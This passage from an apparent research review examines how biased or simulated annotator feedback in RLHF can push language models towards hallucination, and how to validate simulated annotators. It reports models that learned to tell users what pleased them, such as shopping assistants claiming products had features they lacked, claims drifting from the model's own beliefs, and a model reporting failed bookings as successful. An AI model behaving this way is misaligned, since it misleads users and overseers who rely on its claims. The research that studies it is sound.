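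A simulated annotator with a fixed miss rate cannot reproduce this change. In the guess-or-abstain calculation, at a miss rate of 41 per cent, guessing earns more than abstaining when the model is right more than 15 per cent of the time. At 65 per cent, guessing earns more on every question. For the miss rate to respond to the policy, the annotator needs to read the answers, so it could be a prompted or weaker language model. Researchers should also have people judge a sample from each round.

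The acceptance rate should appear beside the hallucination rate, because the product of the two is the share of responses that are false and go unnoticed. If the hallucination rate falls from 40 to 30 per cent while the acceptance rate rises from 41 to 65 per cent, unnoticed false responses increase from about 16 to 20 per cent of all responses.

### Reward models that favour confident answers

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit annotators' preference for confident, fluent answers, and that policies then learn to sound confident at the expense of accuracy. It relies on earlier work for evidence of the annotators' preference. *One Bias After Another* reported that reward models were less accurate when the correct answer was hedged, which is evidence that they favour confidence too.

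There is less evidence for the last step, in which the reward model makes the policy less accurate. Wen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena run is partial evidence, since approval rose and correctness slipped, but it did not isolate confidence from other features the reward model might have rewarded. A direct test would train one policy on the reward model's original scores and another on scores with a bonus for confidence subtracted, then compare the policies' false answers. A similar pair of runs could test the effect of a preference for length.

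### Feedback before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied what the annotator knew. Their policies were shopping assistants based on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B simulated customers who needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customers could not see the products' features, so they had to ask the assistant.

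To produce a preference label, the simulated customer talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy, and said which shop's service was more satisfactory. In one version, it judged the service immediately. In the other, it first learned whether its purchase had the required feature, which Liang and colleagues call "partial hindsight". They collected 10,000 training labels and 1,000 validation labels for each assistant.

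The outcome score was +1 if the customer bought a suitable product, lower but still positive if they overpaid for it when price mattered, 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought an unsuitable product. The Llama-2-7B assistant trained with PPO on immediate labels earned a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average outcome was −0.71. At least 71 per cent of its customers must therefore have bought something unsuitable. With labels given in hindsight, the average outcome was +0.18 and satisfaction remained high.

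Both sets of labels came from the same simulated customer, so the comparison separates the effect of the annotator's ignorance from most other effects of training. The setup is an extreme case, though, because the customers could not check claims before giving immediate feedback. Annotators who can search the web should miss fewer falsehoods.

Outside shopping, models trained on immediate labels also did worse than the original models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Models trained on hindsight labels did better than the originals. The models had to choose between a true and a false answer, so the test could not measure whether they had become less willing to abstain.

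Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained Llama-3-8B assistants. Immediate ratings were almost equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the model trained on immediate labels and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight labels. After people learned what they had bought, the first model's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Among buyers, 64 per cent of those who used the first model regretted their purchase, compared with 23 per cent of those who used the second.

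The first model reportedly hallucinated in eight of ten shopping scenarios (80 per cent) and the second in none. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few scenarios, the first model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The human study did not include the original model, so it can't show how much either kind of training changed the rate.

### What the model believes and what it claims

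A false claim may come from a false belief or from indifference to what the model has good reason to believe. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes using the shopping assistants trained on immediate labels in *RLHS*. They either told Llama-3-8B whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted or withheld that information, then recorded what the model claimed.

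| Information given to the assistant | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When it had no information, the assistant admitted this 62.3 per cent of the time before training and 9.7 per cent after. The trained model looks better on a test that includes only products with the feature, so a hallucination test needs questions whose correct answer is "no" or "I don't know".

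To measure belief, they asked the model the same thing as a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability p that it gave to the statement being true. They compared p with its claim to the customer, y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

indifference = 1 − | correlation of p and y |

Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index is 0 when a model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. It is also near 0 for a consistent liar, so only the sign of the correlation between claims and beliefs distinguishes the two cases. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. Part of the rise may reflect how often the trained model said yes, because nearly constant answers cannot correlate strongly with beliefs.

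Unverified claims rose by 55.6 per cent in the shopping conversations, but by only 9.4 per cent in a broader set of advice scenarios and 4.2 per cent on political prompts. A language model identified these claims. In a check on its judgements, people agreed only weakly with one another about which answers were misleading, so the smaller increases are less certain. The two papers share trained models, so they are not independent evidence that immediate feedback causes false claims.

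### When preference training reduces hallucination

Preference training can also make a model more accurate. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, RLHF reduced Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 54.1 to 49.6 per cent and raised its right answers from 37.7 to 42.9 per cent when the model could consult retrieved documents. The model abstained about 8 per cent of the time both with and without RLHF, so the improvement did not come just from answering fewer questions. Without documents, however, RLHF raised wrong answers from 53.1 to 57.8 per cent and reduced right answers from 32.1 to 20.7 per cent.

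In tests without documents, RLHF lowered the rate of wrong answers from 44.5 to 35.3 per cent on the CRAG benchmark but raised it from 49.2 to 60.8 per cent on Natural Questions. Averaging across benchmarks hides these opposite effects, so researchers should report each set of questions separately. Effects on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, were small on average.

Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF and DPO reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in model output, as one would expect if annotators recognise those falsehoods. The same annotators might miss an invented date in an obscure biography, so preference training could reduce one kind of hallucination while increasing another.

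The evidence for several rounds is thinner than for one:

| Study | Rounds | Source of feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | One | Reward models and simple tests standing in for people | People accepted more wrong outputs |
| Liang and colleagues, *RLHS* | One | Simulated customers | Immediate feedback led to worse purchases than hindsight |
| Liang and colleagues, *Machine Bullshit* | One, with models from *RLHS* | Simulated customers | More false claims about products |
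| Liu and colleagues | Three | Fixed reward model | Truthfulness score rose from 52.5 to 57.6 |
| Williams and colleagues | Several | Simulated users | The model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded |

The one-round studies did not collect new labels on the trained policy's answers. If Wen and colleagues' evaluators had labelled a second batch, they would probably have approved more falsehoods than in the first, and a policy trained on those labels might have become even more misleading. Wen and colleagues did not test this feedback loop, but their results make it plausible.

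### Hallucination from pretraining

Models hallucinate before any annotator compares their answers. Kalai and colleagues explain this by relating writing to a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can do this task by accepting those above a certain probability. If it can't distinguish true from false statements in this way, it will also produce false ones. Their bound is approximately

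rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging validity

The full formula subtracts two terms. One is small when there are many more plausible falsehoods than valid answers, as with birthdays, and the other is small when the model is well calibrated. A second estimate covers arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

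The bound applies to calibrated pretrained models and does not make hallucination inevitable after further training. A system could avoid hallucinating by answering from a fixed database and otherwise saying "I don't know".

The unbiased comparison run can separate these errors from annotator bias if both runs start from the same policy, because gaps in that policy's knowledge will affect both. The researcher should also test the policy before round 1 and divide the test questions into those it got right, got wrong and declined to answer. Annotator bias may show up mainly as new guesses on questions the policy used to decline.

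### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers, which used no preference labels, raised Llama's rate of wrong answers from 53.1 to 75.2 per cent and eliminated abstentions.

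They also looked for unfamiliar questions by sampling 256 answers to each training question. If none was right, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". Fine-tuning on the altered set produced 33.5 per cent wrong answers, less than half as many as fine-tuning on the original set. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts, because the altered set also gave the model examples of abstaining.

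A bias study can use both versions as starting policies and run biased and unbiased annotators from each. If hallucination is high from the ordinary starting policy with both annotators, fine-tuning is the more likely cause. If it rises only with the biased annotator, whatever the starting policy, the labels are the cause. Annotators who rewrite answers, as in Cohere's pipelines, can also introduce unfamiliar facts in later rounds, so the biased and unbiased runs should use the same rewritten answers or none.

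### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

A grader who recognises every falsehood can still encourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both errors and abstentions earn 0, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way. They argue that optimising for such benchmarks keeps models guessing when unsure, but they did not train models to measure the effect.

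Wei and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs come closer to an experimental test. Llama stopped abstaining when abstentions scored the same as errors, but it abstained on 48.5 per cent of questions when a right answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. In both runs a program checked the answers against known ones, so errors missed by annotators cannot explain the difference.

Other studies show that the size of the reward for abstaining matters:

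- *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.
- *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an abstention as much reward as a right answer. Qwen3-8B then abstained on 55.2 per cent of questions in one test and 27.5 per cent in another, while its accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent in relative terms. Always abstaining would have earned full marks, but the model would have had to change much more to do so.
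- *KARL* (2026) warns that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can make a model abstain too much. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only errors and abstentions, so abstaining wins and the model stops trying before it finds right answers. Wei and colleagues used the same rewards without such a collapse.
- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward to each question. If the model's estimated chance of being right is p, abstaining earns 1 − p, so answering pays when p is above one half. A further adjustment corrects the model if it abstains too often or too rarely during training.

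To separate this cause from annotator bias, the researcher can independently vary the annotator's miss rate and treatment of abstentions. In the earlier guessing example, a guess was right 30 per cent of the time, and annotators gave credit for abstaining by preferring "I don't know" to a falsehood they recognised. An annotator who gives no such credit would choose either one with equal probability. The table shows how often the guess wins.

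| | Misses no falsehoods | Misses 40% of falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Gives credit for abstaining | 30% | 58% |
| Gives no credit | 65% | 79% |

An annotator who catches every falsehood but gives no credit for abstaining encourages more guessing than one who misses 40 per cent of falsehoods but gives credit for abstaining. A study that compared only an annotator who catches every falsehood and gives this credit with one who misses 40 per cent and gives none would find a large increase in guessing, and could wrongly attribute all of it to missed falsehoods.

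## Checking simulated feedback against human labels

Researchers can defend a simulated annotator by claiming that it agrees with people about individual pairs, ranks training methods in the order people would, or makes the mistakes people make. Most published checks concern agreement or ranking, but conclusions about annotator bias depend on the simulator making the same mistakes as people.

Suppose people label 1,000 pairs, and in 250 of them they reject a confident falsehood. Two simulators each agree with the human labels on 75 per cent of the pairs. One disagrees on a random 250 pairs, and the other disagrees on exactly the 250 where people rejected the falsehood.

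| | Random errors | Errors on confident falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all 1,000 pairs | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement on the 250 confident falsehoods | about 75% | 0% |
| Agreement on the other 750 pairs | about 75% | 100% |

If a simulator's errors are random, the answer that people preferred still wins about 75 per cent of its comparisons with a confident falsehood. A reward model should score that answer about 1.10 higher than the falsehood, and training will make such falsehoods rarer. The other simulator picks the falsehood every time, so training on its labels rewards answers that people turned down. A researcher who trusted this simulator because it agreed with 75 per cent of human labels would blame human feedback for hallucinations that it would have reduced. Both simulators might still rank training methods correctly if the methods differ mainly on the other 750 pairs.

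### Agreement on individual pairs

AlpacaFarm provided an early standard for this kind of check. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues compared their simulator, a pool of 13 prompts, with the majority vote of three crowdworkers. The simulator matched the majority on 65 per cent of pairs, about as often as another crowdworker did (66 per cent). These figures do not show whether the simulator and people disagreed with the majority on the same kinds of pairs.

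The researchers also screened the crowdworkers. They hired 16 of 34 candidates, and all 16 had agreed with the researchers' labels on more than 70 per cent of a 25-question test. They later removed one worker whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Removing workers who disagree with the model under test raises the measured agreement, although removing one probably made little difference.

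More recent models agree with people more often. *TaP* (2025), which presents a framework for generating preference data automatically, found that people agreed with one another on nearly 80 per cent of pairs, people and models on roughly 80 to 90 per cent, and models with one another on more than 90 per cent. This pattern could mean that the models share a bias, but random human errors would produce a similar one. If each model errs on 5 per cent of pairs and each person on 15 per cent, all independently, two models will agree on 90.5 per cent of pairs, a model and a person on 81.5 per cent, and two people on 74.5 per cent. Testing on pairs with a known right answer would help to distinguish the two explanations.

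In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulators could predict individual people's choices. They recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models in an earlier study. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. One model was an ordinary version of Llama, one had instructions based on the person's profile, and two had further training on the earlier ratings. GPT-4o then simulated each participant using that person's profile. It ranked the models after reading the participant's own four conversations in one condition, and after holding new conversations in the other.

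The table compares these rankings with each participant's own. The column for pairs comes from converting Kendall's τ, which measures how similarly two rankings order the same items. The last row compares people's rankings with the scores they gave the same conversations.

| Source of the ranking | Kendall's τ | Pairs of models in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 25% |
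| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The same person's scores | 0.57 | about 79% | 68.8% |

The simulated users did better than chance but agreed with participants far less than participants agreed with themselves. That comparison is demanding because each participant gave the scores and the ranking in the same sitting. A study of pooled labels only needs to predict how often annotators as a group choose each kind of answer, not each person's favourite.

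### Ranking training methods

Simulators have done better at ranking methods. In AlpacaFarm, the win rates from simulated and human judges had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.94 when only the models that Dubois and colleagues trained were included. Among the six training methods with results from both kinds of judge, only two adjacent methods swapped places in the ranking.

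Simulated feedback can rank methods correctly but still give a wrong estimate of how much a method helps. When simulated annotators supplied the labels and judged the results, PPO raised the model's win rate against a fixed rival from 37 to 47 per cent. This gain did not carry over to human judges. With them, the PPO model trained on simulated labels won 43 per cent of comparisons, slightly fewer than the 44 per cent for the model before PPO. Training on human labels raised the human-judged win rate to 55 per cent. PPO therefore ranked first both in simulation and when people supplied the labels and judged the results.

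Higher agreement on pairs did not guarantee a better ranking of methods either. Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt matched human labels at least as often as the pool's did, but they made best-of-1,024 sampling look much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. Randomly flipping 25 per cent of the labels corrected this by reproducing the overoptimisation seen with human labels. But Dubois and colleagues chose that rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced overoptimisation, so the match is partly a result of tuning.

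Kirk and colleagues compared four models' overall popularity with people and with the two kinds of simulated user, and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. With so few models, many different patterns of individual choices could produce correlations this high. The simulated users who read the human conversations also ranked the top two models in the opposite order from people, who had placed them close together.

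Ye and colleagues compared training methods in simulation, then repeated the whole comparison with people. In the simulations, small language models supplied both the example answers for fine-tuning and the preference labels. Several rounds of DPO brought little or no improvement. It worked better to use the preference labels to replace poor example answers with better ones written by the model, then fine-tune again from the start.

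For the human version, workers wrote 1,000 example answers, spending one to two minutes on each. They also made 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds, with 30 to 60 seconds for each. The alternative again beat DPO, but the results looked most like the simulated runs with unreliable example answers and reliable comparisons. The small model had made more damaging comparison errors than the workers did, even though they were under time pressure.

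Ye and colleagues suggest that the everyday instructions in the human study were still easy to judge quickly. They acknowledge that a time limit may not reproduce the mistakes of people who lack the necessary knowledge. People supplied the training data, but GPT-4o judged the final models.

### Making the same mistakes

The AlpacaFarm study compared people and simulated annotators on two stylistic preferences. People chose the longer answer 62 per cent of the time and the simulated annotators 64 per cent. For answers containing lists, the figures were 69 and 63 per cent. Dubois and colleagues concluded that the simulator matched people's stylistic preferences well.

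A simulator can choose the longer answer about as often as people do and still make different mistakes, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Suppose the extra words are useful in half the pairs and padding in the other half. People might choose the longer answer 84 per cent of the time when the words are useful and 40 per cent when they are padding, which averages 62 per cent. A simulator that chooses the longer answer 64 per cent of the time in both cases would almost match that average, but training on its labels would reward padding, while training on the human labels would discourage it.

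Kirk and colleagues came closer to comparing mistakes by estimating the effect of several features at once. Simulated users favoured longer conversations and sycophancy about as much as people did. Each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale multiplied a model's odds of ranking first by about 1.18, after allowing for length and three other traits. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can stand in for people in a study of those two preferences, at least on similar prompts.

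The simulated feedback was much less suitable for studying the effect of position. People ranked the first model in the display top 24.1 per cent of the time and the last one 28.6 per cent. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first model top 44.9 per cent of the time and the last one 7.2 per cent. Because the order was random, this preference for the first position did not favour any particular model, but it probably lowered the agreement with individual people.

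The conversations also differed. A model tended to become more sycophantic in its next turn after a person became more sycophantic towards it, but less sycophantic after a simulated user did. A simulation of annotators who talk to the policy, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did, could therefore get the direction of this effect wrong even if the simulated annotators' final choices showed a realistic preference for sycophancy.

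Using several language models does not necessarily remove their mistakes. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) tested this in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* They combined four models with five prompts to make 20 annotators, which classified 2,459 YouTube replies as rational or not. Most annotators matched the manual label about 85 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, all 20 would have matched it on only 4 per cent of replies. They did so on about 20 per cent, which suggests that some replies were easy for every model. Easy replies could not explain the rest of the pattern. The best explanation the researchers tested was that, on the harder replies, the annotators varied around their own most common answer instead of the manual one.

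The shared errors changed the conclusion of the analysis. The manual labels showed no significant difference in rationality between replies to satirical videos and replies to other videos, but the labels from every model annotator showed a positive relationship between satire and rationality. Choosing the annotator with the best F1 score, a common measure of classification performance, did not reduce this kind of bias across the concepts studied. For rationality, annotators with higher scores were more biased. Classifying replies is different from comparing answers, but the result is a reason not to choose a simulator by overall agreement or rely on a majority vote among models.

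Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared how people and 31 simulators used the same customer-service agent. The 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people, but more with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable. The simulators gave more information up front and complained less when something went wrong.

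They also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings exceeded human ratings by 18 per cent of the scale for the agent's overall performance and by 55 per cent of the scale for its resemblance to a human. Such leniency would matter in a simulation of thumbs-up ratings, but less for preference labels, because adding the same amount to both answers' scores leaves the choice unchanged. A judge that is more lenient towards one kind of answer would still bias the labels.

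A prompt describing how people behave did not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues tried one with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, had similar trouble with a game in which two players each request a sum of money, and a player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other earns a bonus. Telling older models to act as human players, or translating the instructions, changed their choices but did not reliably make them more like people's.

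None of these experiments tested whether simulators overlook the same falsehoods as people. Dubois and colleagues saw hallucinations after training on either kind of label, and could not tell whether training had improved faithfulness. When asked who made Berlin, a model trained on human labels described Otto von Bismarck as a mayor, and one trained on simulated labels claimed that the Romans had renamed the city "Berlinium". Comparing how often the two models invent history would require many more questions.

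### What simulation does well

Human labels are an imperfect standard too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that when people disagreed about how to classify a text, language models and crowdworkers also disagreed more. The crowdworkers agreed with the human coders substantially less often than the models did. Some apparent simulator errors may therefore come from ambiguous questions or careless human labels.

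A study that deliberately adds a bias also needs less realism than one that tries to imitate people fully. For example, a researcher might test what happens if annotators miss 40 per cent of confidently stated falsehoods. Many of the simulator's other faults will affect the biased and unbiased runs alike, so the difference between those runs can still show the effect of the added bias. The researcher needs human evidence for the 40 per cent figure and for the kinds of answers on which annotators make this mistake, but an experiment on questions about dates doesn't require the simulator to match human taste in poetry.

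This advantage is limited because another fault in the simulator can change the effect of the added bias. If truth already has no effect on the simulator's ratings of answers that contain lists, an added preference for confidence may change those ratings much more than it would change people's. The researcher should look for such interactions among the answers that matter most to the study.

Simulation also lets researchers repeat runs to distinguish bias from chance. The same annotators could not repeat four rounds with eight different random seeds without remembering their previous attempts. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then checking a smaller set of easier and harder tasks with people. For a bias study, that smaller set should contain the suspected mistake often enough to measure it.

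### A validation procedure

A researcher can check a simulator's mistakes in six steps:

1. Describe the annotators it should imitate, including their expertise, instructions, tools and time per pair.
2. Take answers from the current policy and establish which are true, using known answers or specialists. Sort the pairs into classes, such as a confident falsehood against a hedged truth, a hedged falsehood against a confident truth, and two true answers that differ only in style.
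3. Ask one group of people to choose between the answers under the conditions in step 1. Ask another group to mark false statements, because looking for errors could make the first group unusually careful.
4. Run the simulator on the same pairs, with each answer first in half of them, and record both its choices and the falsehoods it notices.
5. Adjust the simulator using half of the pairs. On the other half, compare it with people separately for each class.
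6. Repeat the test on answers from later rounds.

The researcher should decide in advance how large a difference between the simulator and real annotators would matter. In the earlier guessing example, where 30 per cent of guesses were right, training rewarded guessing if annotators missed more than about 29 per cent of falsehoods. A simulator with a 40 per cent miss rate would encourage guessing, while real annotators with a 25 per cent miss rate would discourage it.

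For two miss rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of flawed pairs needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Having an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 25 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, takes about 150 pairs in each of two groups, one for people and one for the simulator. Distinguishing 40 from 35 per cent would take nearly 1,500 pairs in each group.

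A "flawed pair" here contains one false answer, and the researcher records whether the annotator notices the falsehood. The annotator's choice alone provides less information. If annotators reject every falsehood they notice and otherwise choose at random, those who miss 40 per cent of falsehoods choose the false answer 20 per cent of the time, and those who miss 25 per cent choose it 12.5 per cent of the time. Detecting this difference in choices takes about 375 pairs per group.

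If one pair in five contains exactly one false answer, the researcher has to check about 750 pairs to find 150 flawed ones. It's quicker to plant errors by changing a date or name in a true answer, but people may notice these more or less easily than the policy's own errors. A test that relies on planted errors should include enough natural ones to check for this difference.

The labels should also come from many people. Suppose five annotators each judge 30 pairs, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. Correcting for this correlation divides the 150 judgements by 3.9, leaving the equivalent of about 38 independent ones. If 50 annotators judge three pairs each, the divisor is only 1.2, which leaves about 125.

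Failing to find a significant difference does not prove that the simulator matches people. If the simulator and the human annotators each miss 40 per cent of 150 falsehoods, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +11 points. The simulator's true miss rate could be well above or below the human one, so the researcher should repeat the training simulation with miss rates across that range.

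People and the simulator can also have equal miss rates but make different mistakes. If each misses 60 of the same 150 falsehoods, about 24 of those misses would overlap by chance alone. An overlap of 50 would suggest that the same features cause both to err, while an overlap near 24 would mean that the simulator matches the number of human mistakes but not their causes. This comparison requires people and the simulator to judge the same pairs, which usually also makes a difference in miss rates easier to detect.

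Validation can go out of date as the policy changes. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent after training. A simulator that matched people before training could have been badly wrong afterwards. By the formula, detecting a change of that size takes about 65 wrong answers per group, so a check in the first and last rounds is feasible.

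A stronger test would train a model on human labels and check whether the simulation predicted how the model changed. Researchers can't set people's miss rates directly, but giving a reference answer to a randomly chosen half of the annotators should help that half miss fewer falsehoods. They would then measure each group's miss rate, simulate training with each rate, and compare the predicted difference in hallucination with the actual difference between models trained on the two groups' labels. With 1,000 labels per group in each of two rounds, at $2 to $5 a label, the labels would cost between $8,000 and $20,000.

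Kirk and colleagues provide a partial example of such a test for sycophancy. The two models trained on people's earlier ratings were 0.5 points more sycophantic on the ten-point scale than the other two models. When the same people rated conversations two years later, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after allowing for length and other traits. New preference labels on these models would therefore probably have rewarded sycophancy again. Kirk and colleagues did not train a second round of models, so their results don't show how much the effect would have accumulated.

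### Matching the simulation to a real pipeline

Developers' procedures, starting with the instructions they give annotators, change which annotator mistakes reach the reward model. AlpacaFarm instructed crowdworkers to consider helpfulness, natural language, accuracy and their own taste, but let them decide how much each mattered. The researchers expected a comparison to take no more than a minute on average. A simulation of a pipeline that requires annotators to check every factual claim should not use miss rates from such quick, general comparisons.

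Screening removes careless workers but can preserve the screener's mistakes. If the researchers who write a qualification test share a misconception, they will reject candidates who correctly answer questions affected by it. The simulation should use the error rates of workers who passed the test, measured against an independent source of truth.

Adjudication, in which another person settles disagreements, works best when annotators make different mistakes. Suppose two annotators each miss 40 per cent of falsehoods independently, and an adjudicator misses 10 per cent of those in dispute. Then 16 per cent of falsehoods get past both annotators and the adjudicator misses another 4.8 per cent, for a total of about 21 per cent. If both annotators miss the same 40 per cent, the adjudicator never sees those falsehoods and the total stays at 40 per cent. Modelling each annotator separately would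 show this difference, which is lost if the simulation only flips the final labels at a single rate.

Experts and fact-checking tools can also change the error rate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* checked several labelling methods against an existing set of human reference labels. On pairs with an uncontroversial answer, people without language-model tools agreed with the reference labels 81 per cent of the time. Combining language models with human guidance raised agreement to 87 per cent, and adding relevant examples to guide the models raised it to 93 per cent. On more subjective pairs, the figures were 76, 77 and 84 per cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that ordinary annotators may not be experts in every area of mathematics or programming, where language models can be more reliable.

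Miss rates from unaided crowdworkers would probably overstate the errors in a pipeline where annotators consult a language model. But these annotators might share the model's mistakes, because they all use the same one. The researcher should therefore measure the combined system rather than assume that human and model errors are independent.

Some pipelines use a language model's preferences without trying to reproduce people's mistakes. Dubois and colleagues contrast AlpacaFarm with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains on feedback from a model and adds no random noise to imitate human annotators. A developer might prefer consistent feedback because, in the AlpacaFarm experiments, PPO won 50 per cent of comparisons judged by people when trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, but 43 per cent when trained on labels from the noisier pool.

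In these pipelines, the model judge's bias is a real bias of the training process. For example, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, used model-generated preference labels for training only where three judgements were unanimous. In a small human check, people preferred a rewritten sentence to a lighter correction in 83.3 per cent of the relevant pairs, compared with 66.7 per cent for the model judges. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these shares give rewriting score advantages of 1.61 and 0.69 respectively. A reward model trained on the judges' labels would therefore favour rewriting less strongly than one trained on the human labels.

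Even when the researchers required unanimity, the model labels sometimes differed from human ones. Where people reached a consensus, the unanimous labels matched it in 77.4 per cent of cases, compared with 57.9 per cent for the labels the researchers discarded. The check covered only 50 pairs of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance.

A researcher can simulate a pipeline of this kind by using the same judge, prompt and filtering rule as its developers. The labels then contain the pipeline's own bias, so the researcher does not need to imitate a human annotator. In some pipelines, such as the loop that Cohere's developers tried, people label the first round and a model labels later ones. A simulation of such a pipeline needs a human-like annotator only in the first round and should then switch to the actual model judge. Simulating a crowdworker in every round would add new human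 errors to the later rounds, where the real pipeline repeats the judge's errors.
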